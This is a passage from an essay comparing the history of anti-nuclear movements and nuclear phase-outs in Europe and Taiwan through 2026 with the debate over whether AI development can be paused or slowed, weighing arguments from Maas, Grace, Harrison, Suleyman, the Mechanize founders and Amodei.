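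Public opinion, divisions among elites, political institutions and the movement's demands all affected the results. In Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, protesters only had to prevent a first reactor. Elsewhere they had to stop a programme on which governments had already spent heavily, so Kolb expected them to do worse. The study's weakness is that it measures success by the gap between planned and actual capacity. Planners often overestimated demand and planned far too much capacity, so the gap includes reactors that went unbuilt for reasons unrelated to protest.

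The sociologist Marco Giugni statistically compared levels of protest over time with later policy in the United States, Italy and Switzerland. He found that protest had little effect by itself, and mattered more when the movement also had political allies and favourable public opinion. Austria fits this pattern well, since the protesters there won only once the People's Party had turned against starting up the reactor. According to Kolb, the evidence that stronger anti-nuclear movements achieved more is weak, or even contradictory from country to country.

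Success can also produce protest, so the effect of protest is harder to measure. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) counted protests in four countries from 1975 to 1989, using one national newspaper in each. After the Chernobyl accident, protest surged in Germany, rose less in Switzerland, and barely changed in France and the Netherlands, although radiation in parts of France was up to four hundred times the normal level.

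Koopmans and Duyvendak attribute the difference to political opportunities. German campaigners were already fighting a reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria, and the Social Democrats supported them. In France every major party still supported nuclear power. They conclude that movements that had blocked or slowed reactors found it easier to win over the public and get people to protest. A simple correlation between large protests and cancelled reactors would therefore exaggerate the protests' effect.

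### What Chernobyl changed

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear power station. After Chernobyl, yearly growth in the number of working reactors fell by 0.7 to 1.2 per country in the 15 democracies, depending on the method, and by at most 0.3 in the other 19. This difference fits the idea that public fear matters more where politicians depend on voters.

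But the study counts reactors when they start running, many years after utilities order them. American utilities had ordered no new reactors since 1978, so the American fleet would have stopped growing at around this time even without the Chernobyl accident. The accident could still have delayed reactors already under construction. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributes the slowdown to such delays in democracies.

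Makarin and colleagues also found that other industries took advantage of the fear. After Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies became more likely to vote against nuclear power, a pattern that had not existed before. In Britain, members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions began speaking against it much more often. The commercial-value claim leaves out that a valuable technology usually threatens somebody else's income. These findings are correlations, but they suggest that the people who stand to lose can become allies of a protest movement.

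### Reactors that were already finished

The dispute over building costs does not matter for a reactor that is already complete. The construction money is a sunk cost, so the only question is whether the electricity is worth more than it costs to keep producing it:

value given up each year = electricity produced × (cost of replacement power − cost of running the reactor)

If a finished reactor costs less to run than the power that would replace it, closing it gives up real value, even if building it was a mistake. At Lazard's American prices for an existing reactor and a new gas plant, the loss is $15 million to $44 million for every billion kilowatt-hours. But a finished reactor can also cost more to run than to replace. Rancho Seco in Sacramento broke down so often that its owner's committee preferred to close it.

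Zwentendorf is the clearest case. Verbund had doubted in 1971 that the reactor was worth building yet, and may have been right, but by 1978 the plant was complete and had all its permits. At Lazard's prices, which are recent and American and so give only a rough sense of scale, its expected annual output of 4.2 billion kilowatt-hours would have been worth roughly $60 million to $185 million more than it cost to produce. The owners' behaviour is better evidence, because they kept paying for the idle plant for more than six years, which makes sense only if they thought it was worth running. Without the referendum, the plant would almost certainly have started. Voters' feelings about Kreisky may also have affected the result, however.

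The two Barsebäck reactors were also valuable when they closed, judging by the roughly 9 billion kronor that closing them cost the Swedish state. But the anti-nuclear movement played only a small part in closing them, and the state compensated the owner.

Caorso is Italy's one strong case. It was only twelve years old when the government closed it permanently, and at 65% of full output it would have produced about 4.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, more than Zwentendorf. Latina is a weaker case because it was small and already 24 years old, with much less value left. Montalto was unfinished, so the test applies to it only in part. The four stations without building sites fail the test, because demand had fallen far short of the forecasts and Italy might never have built them even without protests.

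Germany gave up by far the most. All the reactors that lost their extension in 2011 were complete, and their owners wanted to keep them. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha's first estimate of the extra operating costs, $1.6 billion a year, corresponds closely to the value in the formula. The companies also spent years in court over their lost production, a sign that the plants still had value.

Some German closures are better evidence than others. The 2002 law encouraged owners to close their least profitable reactors first, so Stade and Obrigheim may have been worth little by the time they shut. The last three reactors still produced useful electricity in 2023, but their owners had long been preparing to close them. Nobody started building a German reactor after 1982, but as with the American cancellations, rising costs might have prevented new ones anyway.

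## Which decisions lasted, 2008 to 2026

As of December 2026, Austria, Italy and Germany have no working reactors, while Sweden has six and plans to build more. Sweden and Belgium have repealed their phase-outs. Italy's parliament voted in September 2026 to bring nuclear power back. The Swiss parliament voted in June 2026 to lift the country's ban on new reactors, although voters can still overturn that decision.

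These reversals are a fair objection to using nuclear power as a precedent. If a valuable technology returns once people stop fearing it, a movement can delay it but not stop it, and the commercial-value claim is roughly right in the long run. The objection is weaker if the technology's owners did not ask for the reversals, or if nobody builds anything afterwards.

### Sweden repeals its phase-out and looks for builders

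The Centre Party had led the opposition to Swedish reactors since 1973, and its change of position made the repeal possible. In 2005 it joined an alliance with three parties that favoured nuclear power. Its leaders said climate change and rising electricity prices had made the phase-out unrealistic. Bergenäs adds that the party needed the alliance to have a chance of governing. The four parties won the 2006 election after agreeing to leave the subject alone for most of their first term.

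On 5 February 2009 Sweden's governing parties announced that companies could build up to ten new reactors at existing sites to replace old ones. By then 62% of Swedes supported nuclear power and 19% opposed it. The prime minister, Fredrik Reinfeldt, said he did not feel committed to the 1980 referendum because it gave no guidance on how to replace the electricity from nuclear power.

Replacing it would have been difficult. Hydropower already produced 47% of Sweden's electricity, slightly more than the reactors did, and the law protected the large rivers that remained undammed. Coal and gas conflicted with the country's climate policy. Sweden would have had to triple its biofuel generation to replace a single reactor, which implies about 21 times the existing capacity for all ten. (Bergenäs makes it 30 times, apparently by multiplying three by ten.)

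Sweden's parliament approved the repeal of the phase-out in June 2010 by two votes. The government had said that it would not subsidise new reactors, and no company built one. Between 2015 and 2020 the owners retired four old reactors, two at Oskarshamn and two at Ringhals, which was twice as many as the government had closed under the phase-out. The owners blamed low electricity prices and a special tax on reactor capacity.

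Sweden's parliament removed the limit of ten reactors from January 2024, along with the rule that confined them to existing sites, and in 2025 it approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones. In June 2026 the state also became a part-owner of Videberg Kraft, a company that plans to build reactors at Ringhals, according to *Nästa stora steg för ny kärnkraft i Sverige* (2026), a press release from Regeringskansliet, the Swedish Government Offices. Two more applications were public by the end of August, one from a newly formed company seeking state support (Regeringskansliet, *Regeringen tar emot ansökan om stöd till nytt kärnkraftsprojekt*, 2026) and one from the reactor developer Blykalla seeking approval for a site in Tierp, north of Stockholm (Regeringskansliet, *Ännu en ansökan om etablering av ny kärnkraft*, 2026).

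Companies failed in 2004 to get a guarantee against the decisions of later governments, and they still have reason to want one. In June 2026 an official inquiry proposed new compensation for nuclear power that closes because of political decisions, according to Regeringskansliet's *Utredning föreslår ny ersättning för kärnkraft som avvecklas* (2026). If Sweden adopts the proposal, taxpayers will carry the risk of political closure, which exists largely because of the earlier closures.

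Sweden's election in September 2026 did not change its plan to expand nuclear power. The Social Democrats won the most votes but could not form a government. The Centre Party had promised during the campaign to support them, but on 29 November it joined Prime Minister Ulf Kristersson's centre-right parties. Under their agreement, "the planned expansion of new nuclear power will continue" (Cunnane 2026, *New Swedish government to maintain nuclear focus*). The agreement also calls for more offshore wind.

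### Italy votes no again, and parliament tries again

Silvio Berlusconi's government took office in 2008 with a plan to build reactors again. It wanted them to supply a quarter of Italy's electricity, and Berlusconi agreed with the French president, Nicolas Sarkozy, to buy four large reactors from France. Opponents collected signatures for a referendum against the new nuclear law, and the Constitutional Court allowed their question in January 2011, two months before the Fukushima accident. A referendum needed a turnout of 50% to be valid, and none in Italy had reached the required turnout since 1995. The accident therefore did not cause the vote, but it probably helped to make it valid by raising turnout.

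After the accident, the government declared a moratorium of at least a year and rewrote the law, but kept the option of resuming the programme. The courts let the referendum go ahead with a reworded question. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* reports that 25.6 million people voted to delete the provisions on 12 and 13 June 2011, which was 94.05% of valid votes on a turnout of 54.79%.

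Italians were much less united than the 94% suggests. Supporters of reactors had a better chance of defeating the proposal by staying at home than by voting no, because a turnout below half would have made the vote invalid. Three other questions on the same ballot, two about water companies and one about a law that helped Berlusconi avoid trial, also won about 95%. A better measure is the share of all eligible Italians who voted against the nuclear programme, which was about half, compared with 46% on the siting question in 1987. The vote cancelled a plan for reactors that nobody had started building.

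An abrogative referendum cannot stop parliament from legislating on the same subject again. In a 2012 ruling on local public services, cited by Giornale di Brescia, the Constitutional Court said that parliament may not restore in substance what voters have deleted. Parliament may pass different rules, but whether they are different enough depends on their content and on how circumstances have changed. It does not have to wait for a fixed period first.

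Giorgia Meloni's government has now used this freedom. The lower house passed its nuclear bill in June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, and the Senate gave final approval on 23 September by 81 to 51. According to Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026), the law instructs the government to write detailed rules on licensing, safety, sites and waste within 12 months. It also provides for compensation to areas that host reactors, much like the payments that Italians voted to abolish in 1987. It does not approve any reactor or name any site.

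The energy minister, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, told parliament on 2 December that officials were still finishing the main drafts (Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Nucleare*). He hopes the first plants will run in 2033 or 2034. The French state company EDF and its Italian partners want a first reactor by 2035, according to World Nuclear News' *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (2026).

Both dates depend on small modular reactors, which would be built largely in factories and are not yet commercially proven in Europe. *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (Zampano, 2026), an Associated Press report, gives industry estimates of €3 billion to €6 billion for a 300-megawatt reactor, which would have about a third of Caorso's capacity. Even the lower estimate, €10,000 per kilowatt, slightly exceeds the cost per kilowatt of the American reactors finished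 after Three Mile Island; the higher one is €20,000. Michele Governatori of the energy think tank ECCO expects the new rules to show that private investors have little interest in building reactors.

On the fifteenth anniversary of Italy's 2011 referendum, Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio, a former environment minister, called for a new referendum against nuclear power (Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026)). Pichetto Fratin had said a week earlier that he was not afraid of a referendum (Sky TG24's *Pichetto Fratin* (2026)). A new vote could hardly take place before 2028, because Italian law bars requests for a referendum in the last year of a parliament, and the current parliament's term ends in October 2027.

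In a June 2026 poll that Zampano cites, about 55% of Italians supported new kinds of nuclear plants, and support was strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. To win another referendum, opponents would also need half the electorate to vote again, this time perhaps without a recent accident. They may do better locally, since Italy has still not built a national store for its old radioactive waste because no community in the areas experts consider suitable will accept it.

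### Germany regrets its exit and keeps it

At a nuclear summit near Paris in March 2026, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen called the move away from nuclear power a "strategic mistake". German Chancellor Friedrich Merz, a member of her party, responded that earlier governments had made the decision and that nobody could now reverse it. "I regret this," he said (Thurau, 2026, *Germany won't return to nuclear power, chancellor says*).

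Chancellor Merz could not easily get a reversal through parliament. The Social Democrats, his junior coalition partners, oppose new reactors, so he would need votes from the far-right Alternative for Germany, which he refuses to work with. The Christian Democrats campaigned in early 2025 to reopen the closed plants, but de Rougemont and Debiez write that the attempt failed because of the Social Democrats, how far dismantling had progressed, and a petition that gathered 150,000 signatures in a few days.

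The former operators do not want to return either. Markus Krebber, who now runs RWE, which had sued over the phase-out, says a private company cannot invest in small reactors because no supplier will commit to a fixed price and construction time. EnBW considers both building new plants and restarting old ones uneconomic, according to *The Clear Benefits of Phasing Out Nuclear Power*, a column from the Heinrich Böll Foundation, which is close to the Greens.

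Dismantling also leaves less to restart every year. By the autumn of 2024, the owners of Germany's last three reactors all had permits to dismantle them. In October 2025, RWE blew up the cooling towers at Gundremmingen, a plant whose last reactor had closed in 2021. To restart a reactor, an owner would have to replace the missing parts, rehire staff and get a new licence, which the law currently forbids.

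The Heinrich Böll Foundation argues that Germany would be much worse off without the phase-out, because renewables are now the cheapest source of electricity and nuclear power the most expensive. That is a good argument against building new reactors, but a less persuasive one for closing finished reactors, whose construction costs were already sunk. The foundation's estimate of €170 billion for waste disposal by 2100 has the same weakness, because Germany would have to deal with most of that waste anyway.

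Germany, like Austria at Zwentendorf, built a reactor that never started. Builders completed the experimental reactor at Kalkar, on the Rhine, in 1985, and the site is now an amusement park.

### Austria keeps its ban and imports electricity

Austria has gone furthest in making its decision hard to undo. In 1999 parliament put the ban on nuclear power stations into the constitution, so a simple majority can no longer repeal it, and no large party wants to. The regional utility EVN bought the Zwentendorf plant in 2005, has put solar panels on the site and rents out the reactor building for training.

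Austria's ban covers reactors in the country but not the use of nuclear electricity. In most years since 2001 Austria has imported more power than it exported, and several of its neighbours, including the Czech Republic, run reactors. Since 2015 Austrian suppliers have had to show certificates of origin for all the electricity they sell, and they buy these from non-nuclear plants. This sends money to those plants, but Czech nuclear power can still flow over the border.

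Italy did the same on a larger scale. Zampano describes it as one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from reactors in neighbouring countries. Both countries kept some of the benefit of nuclear power after giving up their own, which made their decisions easier to maintain. If every country in Europe had closed its reactors at once, neither could have imported this electricity.

### Recent tests in Belgium, Switzerland and Taiwan

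In 2003, when its seven reactors supplied over half of its electricity, Belgium decided to close them all by 2025. In March 2022, a few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, the government chose to keep two of them running until 2035. Parliament then repealed the phase-out in May 2025 by 102 votes to 8, with 31 abstentions, and lifted the ban on new reactors. De Rougemont and Debiez, who oppose nuclear power, point out that Engie, the owner, had refused to extend two other reactors and considered it unrealistic to run the two extended ones beyond 2035.

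In response to a popular initiative against blackouts, the Swiss parliament voted on 19 June 2026 to lift the ban on new reactors that voters had accepted in 2017. Opponents needed 50,000 signatures to force a referendum and submitted 78,922 valid ones, according to Corriere del Ticino's *Legge federale sull'energia nucleare, referendum riuscito* (2026). The vote can take place on 28 February 2027 at the earliest. The opponents, who include the Greens, the Social Democrats and part of the Centre party, argue that parliament is ignoring three earlier votes for renewable energy. Swiss voters can veto the repeal of a ban as easily as a new ban, a protection that opponents of repeal in Sweden and Belgium lacked.

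Taiwan closed its last reactor, at Maanshan, in May 2025. That August about 4.3 million people voted to restart the plant if the safety authority agreed, and 1.5 million (26%) voted against. The proposal still failed, leaving the phase-out in place, because a Taiwanese referendum needs yes votes from a quarter of the electorate, about 5 million people. This threshold helped Taiwan's opponents of nuclear power, whereas Italy's turnout rule had made repeal harder for opponents there.

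### Climate, security and data centres

Climate was the main reason for Sweden's change of policy in 2009, well before AI's electricity demand became a concern. Fossil fuels produced only about a tenth of the country's electricity, and the government did not want that share to grow. After 2022, governments also cited energy security. Belgium extended the operation of its two reactors in direct response to the war in Ukraine, and Meloni's government in Italy points to Russia's invasion, climate targets and rising demand for electricity.

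Data centres are part of that rising demand, but Italian ministers mention them alongside electric heating and transport, and nothing suggests that data centres decided the matter. In Germany, Thurau traces the recurring debate to unsteady wind and solar output and to gas and oil shortages during the wars in Ukraine and Iran. AI has had a clearer effect in the United States. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could afford to restart it. But that reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, not because of a vote or a ban.

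Commercial value therefore explains some of the reversals better than others. It helps explain why Sweden kept its working reactors, which produced cheap electricity that would have been expensive to replace. It explains the plans for new reactors less well, because governments want them for climate and security reasons and have had to offer loans, guaranteed prices and part-ownership to attract builders. Engie, RWE and EnBW, which know the nuclear business well, have declined to go further. The political risk that opponents created may partly explain their reluctance, but high construction costs would deter them anyway.

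### Whether decisions lasted longer where reactors were few

The table lists the countries by how much of their electricity came from reactors at the time of the decision. The shares are approximate.

| Decision | Nuclear share | Main substitutes | How long it held | Left in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria, 1978 | 0% | Hydropower, coal, imports | 48 years so far | A plant without fuel |
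| Italy, 1987 | 3% | Gas, oil, imports | No reactors since 1990; law reversed in 2009 and 2026 | Old plants awaiting or undergoing dismantling |
| Taiwan, 2017 | 13% | Gas, coal | No reactors since May 2025 | Two idle reactors at Maanshan |
| Sweden, 1980 | 25% | Oil, coal, saving energy | 30 years on paper | Six working reactors |
| Germany, 2002 | 30% | Coal, gas, renewables, imports | 24 years, apart from the extension of 2010–11 | Reactors in various stages of dismantling |
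| Switzerland, 2017 (new reactors only) | 33% | Hydropower, solar, imports | 9 years so far; vote due | Four working reactors |
| Belgium, 2003 | 55% | Gas, imports | 22 years | Two working reactors |

The four countries without a working reactor are Germany and the three that had depended least on nuclear power. If prior dependence made no difference, a pattern at least this strong would appear by chance about one time in 17. This suggests that dependence mattered, but the seven countries are not a random sample, and Taiwan's exit is too recent to be strong evidence. Switzerland's four working reactors do not mean that its decision failed, because it never set a date for closing them.

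Prior use probably matters because it affects how long a phase-out takes. A country with few reactors can close them before the next election or energy crisis. One that gets a third of its electricity from them usually sets a distant deadline, as Sweden and Belgium did, which gives several later governments a chance to cancel the phase-out. Cancelling costs little while the reactors are still running. Once the owner has dismantled them, a government that changes its mind has to pay for new ones and wait ten years or more.

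Germany is the clearest exception. It gave up a large working industry, and its exit survived a change of government and a gas shortage. But the exit nearly failed, because the 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes might have lasted without Fukushima. Germany also had plenty of coal power and was willing to use it, whereas Sweden was unwilling to rely on coal. A lasting phase-out needs a substitute that is both available and acceptable, which is one reason people who think AI has no substitute expect any halt to be brief.

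Italy fits the pattern only in part. It had very little nuclear power to give up, yet its parliament has twice voted to return to it, so low prior use did not settle the political argument. It did leave Italy with no reactors to restart. A referendum ended the first attempt before construction began, and the second has so far produced a law requiring the government to write more rules.

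## The argument over AI from 2022 to 2026

Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, was among the first to look to history for ways of slowing AI down. His *Paths Untaken* (2022), published in Verfassungsblog in August 2022, collected cases of technological restraint, which he defined as an indefinite decision not to develop a technology, or at least not to use it. His nuclear examples were mostly military and did not include civilian nuclear power. Governments had started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them, and plans for nuclear-powered aircraft failed because of their cost and risk.

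Maas thought people underestimate how often restraint happens because they remember the failures of arms control and forget the technologies that nobody built. He was still cautious about expecting restraint with AI. It had been easier when a technology took a long time to develop and earned nothing in the meantime, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it, and he found these conditions weak or missing in AI. Nuclear power meets them much better, partly because a reactor earns nothing until it is finished, whereas an AI company can sell one model while it develops the next.

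In December 2022, Katja Grace of AI Impacts published *Let's think about slowing down AI*, which listed nuclear energy among the valuable technologies that people seemed to have slowed drastically out of concern for safety or ethics. Grace complained that people treated the economic pressure to build AI as unlimited, when real incentives are finite and other considerations often outweigh them. Three months later, AI Impacts published its case study of nuclear power, which concluded that technological development "is not inevitable".

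Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, was much more pessimistic in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He wants "containment", which *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman's The Coming Wave* (2025) defines as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down a technology at any stage of its development or use. Germany and Italy contained nuclear power in this sense within their own borders. But Suleyman based his forecast on general-purpose technologies, such as printing and electricity, which spread through the whole economy and which nobody has contained for long. *Efficacy of AI Activism* (Harrison, 2023) quotes him as writing that the option of not building "isn't there".

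### Harrison's estimate for Germany

Harrison wrote the review partly to answer Suleyman. Individual inventors developed many earlier general-purpose technologies, whereas a few very large companies build frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) amid rivalry between the United States and China. Harrison therefore looked for technologies that had similar backers and had aroused similar fears. Suleyman's own examples also include some very long delays. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, more than 250 years after Gutenberg's.

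The review covers protests against geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, genetically modified crops and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Harrison spent two to four hours researching each case (the summary says two to five) and then estimated how far protest had changed the probability of the outcome:

effect of protest = probability with protests − probability without protests

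The estimate for Germany is that protest raised the chance of the 2011 to 2023 nuclear phase-out by 10 to 30 percentage points. For example, if the chance without protest was 50%, protest would have raised it to between 60% and 80%.

Harrison acknowledges that this estimate is an informed guess, asks experts to correct it and discloses having taken part in AI protests. It is also unclear which protests the comparison removes. An effect of 10 to 30 points seems reasonable if it removes only the demonstrations of 2011, because Germany would still have had the 2002 phase-out law, a strong Green party and the Fukushima accident. The estimate looks much too low if the comparison removes the whole movement since the occupation at Wyhl, since Germany would then probably have had neither the law nor the party.

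Harrison also wrongly lists Italy among countries that "have never introduced nuclear power". Italy had four nuclear stations and had closed them all by 1990, as AI Impacts had reported seven months before Harrison's piece. The mistake makes Harrison's case look weaker than it is, because a country usually gives up more by closing a working station than by never building one.

Harrison estimates that Germany's 2010 extension of reactor lifetimes would have earned the companies about €73 billion in extra profit. The compensation rate agreed in 2021 implies a lower figure, €56 billion, but the companies lost a great deal on either estimate. Harrison concludes that activists can defeat powerful commercial interests. The review also concedes, as AI's defenders would later argue, that the makers of frontier AI models are much less likely to support a phase-out because the models have "no obvious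 substitutes". The chemical company DuPont, by contrast, came to support limits on CFCs when it saw that it could profit from replacements.

### Who would have earned the money

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws lessons from nuclear power, geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Society might have gained hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars from these technologies, but it is unclear who could have kept the money, so the financial incentive that people resisted might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. The post calls this uncertainty "the biggest reason for doubt" about whether the cases show strong resistance.

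The American figures illustrate the problem. AI Impacts estimates that if regulation had kept reactors cheap, moving a fifth of US electricity from coal to nuclear power would save $16 billion a year in direct costs and prevent about $30 billion of climate damage and 20,000 deaths from air pollution. At nearly $8 million per death, the value implied by the first study of Germany's closures, the lives saved would be worth about $160 billion. The direct saving would then be only about 8% of the total benefit, and utilities with regulated prices would have to pass much of it on to their customers. Power companies would not be paid for the health benefits. If the reactors replaced gas instead of coal, there would be hardly any direct saving.

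AI companies could probably keep a larger share. Amodei imagines AI companies, chip makers and related businesses earning about $3 trillion a year, and explains the figure in a footnote. He puts the total value of labour at $60 trillion a year and supposes that AI does a quarter of the work at a fifth of the human price:

$60 trillion × 25% × 20% = $3 trillion

People would have charged $15 trillion for the same work, so the sellers of AI would receive 20% of its value and their customers would save the other $12 trillion. Competition between AI companies could lower the price and leave more for the customers. The sellers' 20% share agrees with AI Impacts, which expected in 2023 that AI's value would be easier to capture than nuclear power's.

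The $15 trillion is now paid to workers as wages, so those workers might join the opposition. Some would find other work if AI replaced them, but many would not find it quickly. After Chernobyl, American politicians who received money from fossil-fuel companies and British politicians sponsored by miners' unions turned against nuclear power. AI threatens far more incomes than reactors did, so it could create more opponents, even though the large profits from replacing workers also make it hard to stop.

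The value-capture objection is weaker in the German case, because the power companies expected to keep much of the profit from the 2010 extension. That makes the extension a better nuclear example for answering this objection than the reactors that American utilities never built.

### The argument from substitutes

The most direct attack on the nuclear precedent came in October 2025 from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, reason roughly as follows:

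- A society can easily restrain a technology if it has substitutes that work about as well and cost little more.
- Nuclear power had such substitutes in coal, oil, gas and hydropower.
- If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, attempts to prevent it fail.
- AI that can do every job will offer such advantages, and nothing else can provide them.
- So somebody will build it, whatever anyone else decides.

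They are largely right about nuclear power. Austria and Italy had acceptable substitutes, while Sweden had fewer and still has reactors. But the substitutes were often worse than the argument implies. In a study for the Swedish government, Bergman projected that a fast phase-out would reduce household consumption by 2 to 3%, and nearly 39% of voters chose it anyway. In Germany, the coal that replaced nuclear power killed people every year.

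AI also has a substitute, since people do most of this work now, but they would cost more. On Amodei's assumptions, human work would be five times as expensive as AI. At Lazard's prices, electricity from a new American gas plant costs about one and a half to two and a half times as much as electricity from an existing reactor. AI would therefore be harder to give up than a finished reactor, but for ordinary work the difference is one of degree. The argument that AI has no substitute is stronger for work that people cannot do at any price, such as finding a cure that no scientist has found so far.

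The evidence that prevention always fails is more mixed. Barnett and colleagues call nuclear weapons the "true test", because no conventional weapon comes close to them, and many countries built and stockpiled them despite treaties. Yet most of the weapons programmes that Maas counted ended without a bomb. The journalist Garrison Lovely adds in *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (The Guardian, 2025) that the number of warheads has fallen to less than a fifth of its 1986 peak. So governments have been fairly good at limiting how many countries have nuclear weapons, but they did not stop the great powers from getting them. That record would not reassure anyone who thinks even one dangerous AI system would be too many.

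Their other examples are Catholic monarchies that censored the printing press, British laws against exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on encryption, which collapsed within five years. Smugglers took the machine designs abroad, and encryption software spread over the internet. A trained AI model is just as easy to copy, but the computers needed to train one are harder to copy.

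Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning looks like a real counterexample, but they answer that it would take decades or centuries to give any country an advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, objects that this reasoning makes the theory impossible to disprove. If people give up a technology, the theory's defenders can always decide afterwards that it was not important enough to count. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago also uses the energy example against the theory, arguing that people can create a substitute on purpose. Wind and solar power were once too expensive to replace fossil fuels, and they became competitive because governments and investors supported them for years before they were profitable.

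German campaigners did much the same when they promoted wind and solar power from the 1970s. For AI, Drago suggests developing tools that make workers more productive, so that employers have an alternative to replacing them. The German timetable is discouraging, however, because renewables took decades to grow and coal filled much of the gap when the reactors closed. Drago warns that tools for workers could become too expensive compared with the alternatives, as nuclear power did, if companies automate enough jobs first.

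### What the founders concede about delay

Barnett and colleagues concede that even when a technology has overwhelming advantages, "delaying or regulating its use may be possible." They deny only that humanity can give it up permanently. Since a pause is a delay, their argument about inevitability, even if right, does not show that a pause would fail.

Delay also costs investors much less than a permanent ban. Suppose, for illustration, that AI would bring in Amodei's $3 trillion every year for ever, and that investors discount future income at 5% a year. The whole stream is then worth $3 trillion ÷ 0.05, or $60 trillion, and a delay of n years destroys this much of it:

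loss = $60 trillion × (1 − 1/1.05ⁿ)

| Length of delay | Value lost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $2.9 trillion | 5% |
| 5 years | $13 trillion | 22% |
| 10 years | $23 trillion | 39% |
| For ever | $60 trillion | 100% |

Companies would still fight hard to avoid losing $2.9 trillion, and that figure applies only if everyone stops together. A company that paused alone might permanently lose its place to a competitor.

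The founders' remaining argument is that a pause would be undesirable. They expect full automation to bring enormous wealth and medical cures that would greatly lengthen billions of lives, so people would die waiting. This is a serious drawback, but they do not discuss the danger that AI itself might cause a catastrophe, which is the usual reason for wanting a pause. Anyone who thinks five more years of safety research would make a catastrophe much less likely has to weigh that against five years without the cures, and the claim that AI will arrive eventually does not help with that choice. Lovely similarly argues in The Guardian that it matters a great deal whether human-level AI arrives in five years, 20 or 100.

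The Mechanize essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Drago finds this revealing, because people who really thought an outcome was inevitable would not need to work for it. This is not quite fair, since the founders can consistently believe that full automation is certain and still want it sooner. But in that case they believe that people's choices affect the date, which is all that supporters of a pause need to assume.

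### How AI compares with nuclear power

| | Nuclear power | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of benefit | €3–8 billion a year in Germany | About $3 trillion a year in revenue, if Amodei is right |
| Who receives it | Utilities, often publicly owned or with regulated prices | Mainly private companies and their customers |
| Substitutes | Coal, gas, hydropower, renewables, imports | Human workers, older or more specialised AI |
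| Effect of stopping alone | Neighbours may sell electricity | Rivals may gain an economic or military lead |
| Visibility | A reactor is easy to recognise | A data centre is easy to see, but its use is not |
| Present use | 0 to 55% of a country's electricity at the time of the decision | More than a billion users |

The most striking difference is the amount of money involved. In their published study, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha estimate that Germany's reactor closures cost €3 to 8 billion a year, or about 0.1 to 0.2% of the country's 2019 GDP of about €3.5 trillion. Amodei equates 2% of American GDP with $600 billion today, which implies an economy of about $30 trillion. If American companies earned the whole $3 trillion he imagines, it would equal 10% of the economy, a share 40 to 120 times as large as Germany's loss.

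This comparison favors AI. The German figure is a net cost, mostly from deaths, while the $3 trillion is revenue before companies pay for chips, electricity and staff. The $3 trillion is also a forecast by Amodei, who sells the product. In 1975, Goodman and Krymm made a forecast for nuclear power in 2000 that was ten times too high. If Amodei's forecast is too high by the same factor, AI revenue would be $300 billion, or 1% of American GDP, which is still 4 to 12 times Germany's share.

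Sweden in 1980 is a closer match. Bergman predicted that the proposal there would reduce household consumption by 2 to 3%, a loss roughly equivalent to 1% of GDP or slightly more, and voters rejected it. So none of the four countries knowingly gave up anything close to what Amodei expects from AI.

Grace answers that advanced AI has no commercial value if it would probably kill everyone, and that companies would then build it only because they misjudged the risk. The value of AI therefore depends partly on what people believe about its dangers, and those beliefs can change quickly. In Germany, the commercial prospects of 17 reactors changed within days of an accident in Japan, although nothing had happened to the reactors themselves.

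Present use has changed fastest. In 2023 Harrison thought AI would be easier to restrain than fossil fuels, because it had fairly narrow uses and only hundreds of millions of users. Harrison also valued OpenAI and Anthropic at about $30 billion and $5 billion, and expected them to have much less money for lobbying than oil companies. Those figures are badly out of date. Amodei reports that Anthropic's value rose more than sixfold in about a year. He also writes that AI data centres already account for a substantial fraction of American economic growth, but that this reflects spending in the hope of future gains, since AI has not yet made the economy much more productive. Utilities also ordered reactors in the early 1970s in the hope of future gains.

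Lovely's version of the argument in The Guardian has lasted better, because it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Fossil fuels supply 82% of the world's energy, he points out, but nobody depends on a "hypothetical AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most tasks). Governments could stop companies from developing it and still leave today's models and specialised medical systems running. This would be a moratorium, similar to a halt on new reactors. Opponents of nuclear power won six of sixteen votes on new reactors but only one of eight on working ones. But AI companies release new models far more quickly than utilities built reactors, and each release adds to what people would have to give up if a government acted later.

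### Rival countries and the supply of chips

Amodei calls the idea of stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that other companies would build the same systems nearly as fast if one held back, and that authoritarian governments would continue even if every democracy held back. He sees no way to persuade those governments to stop.

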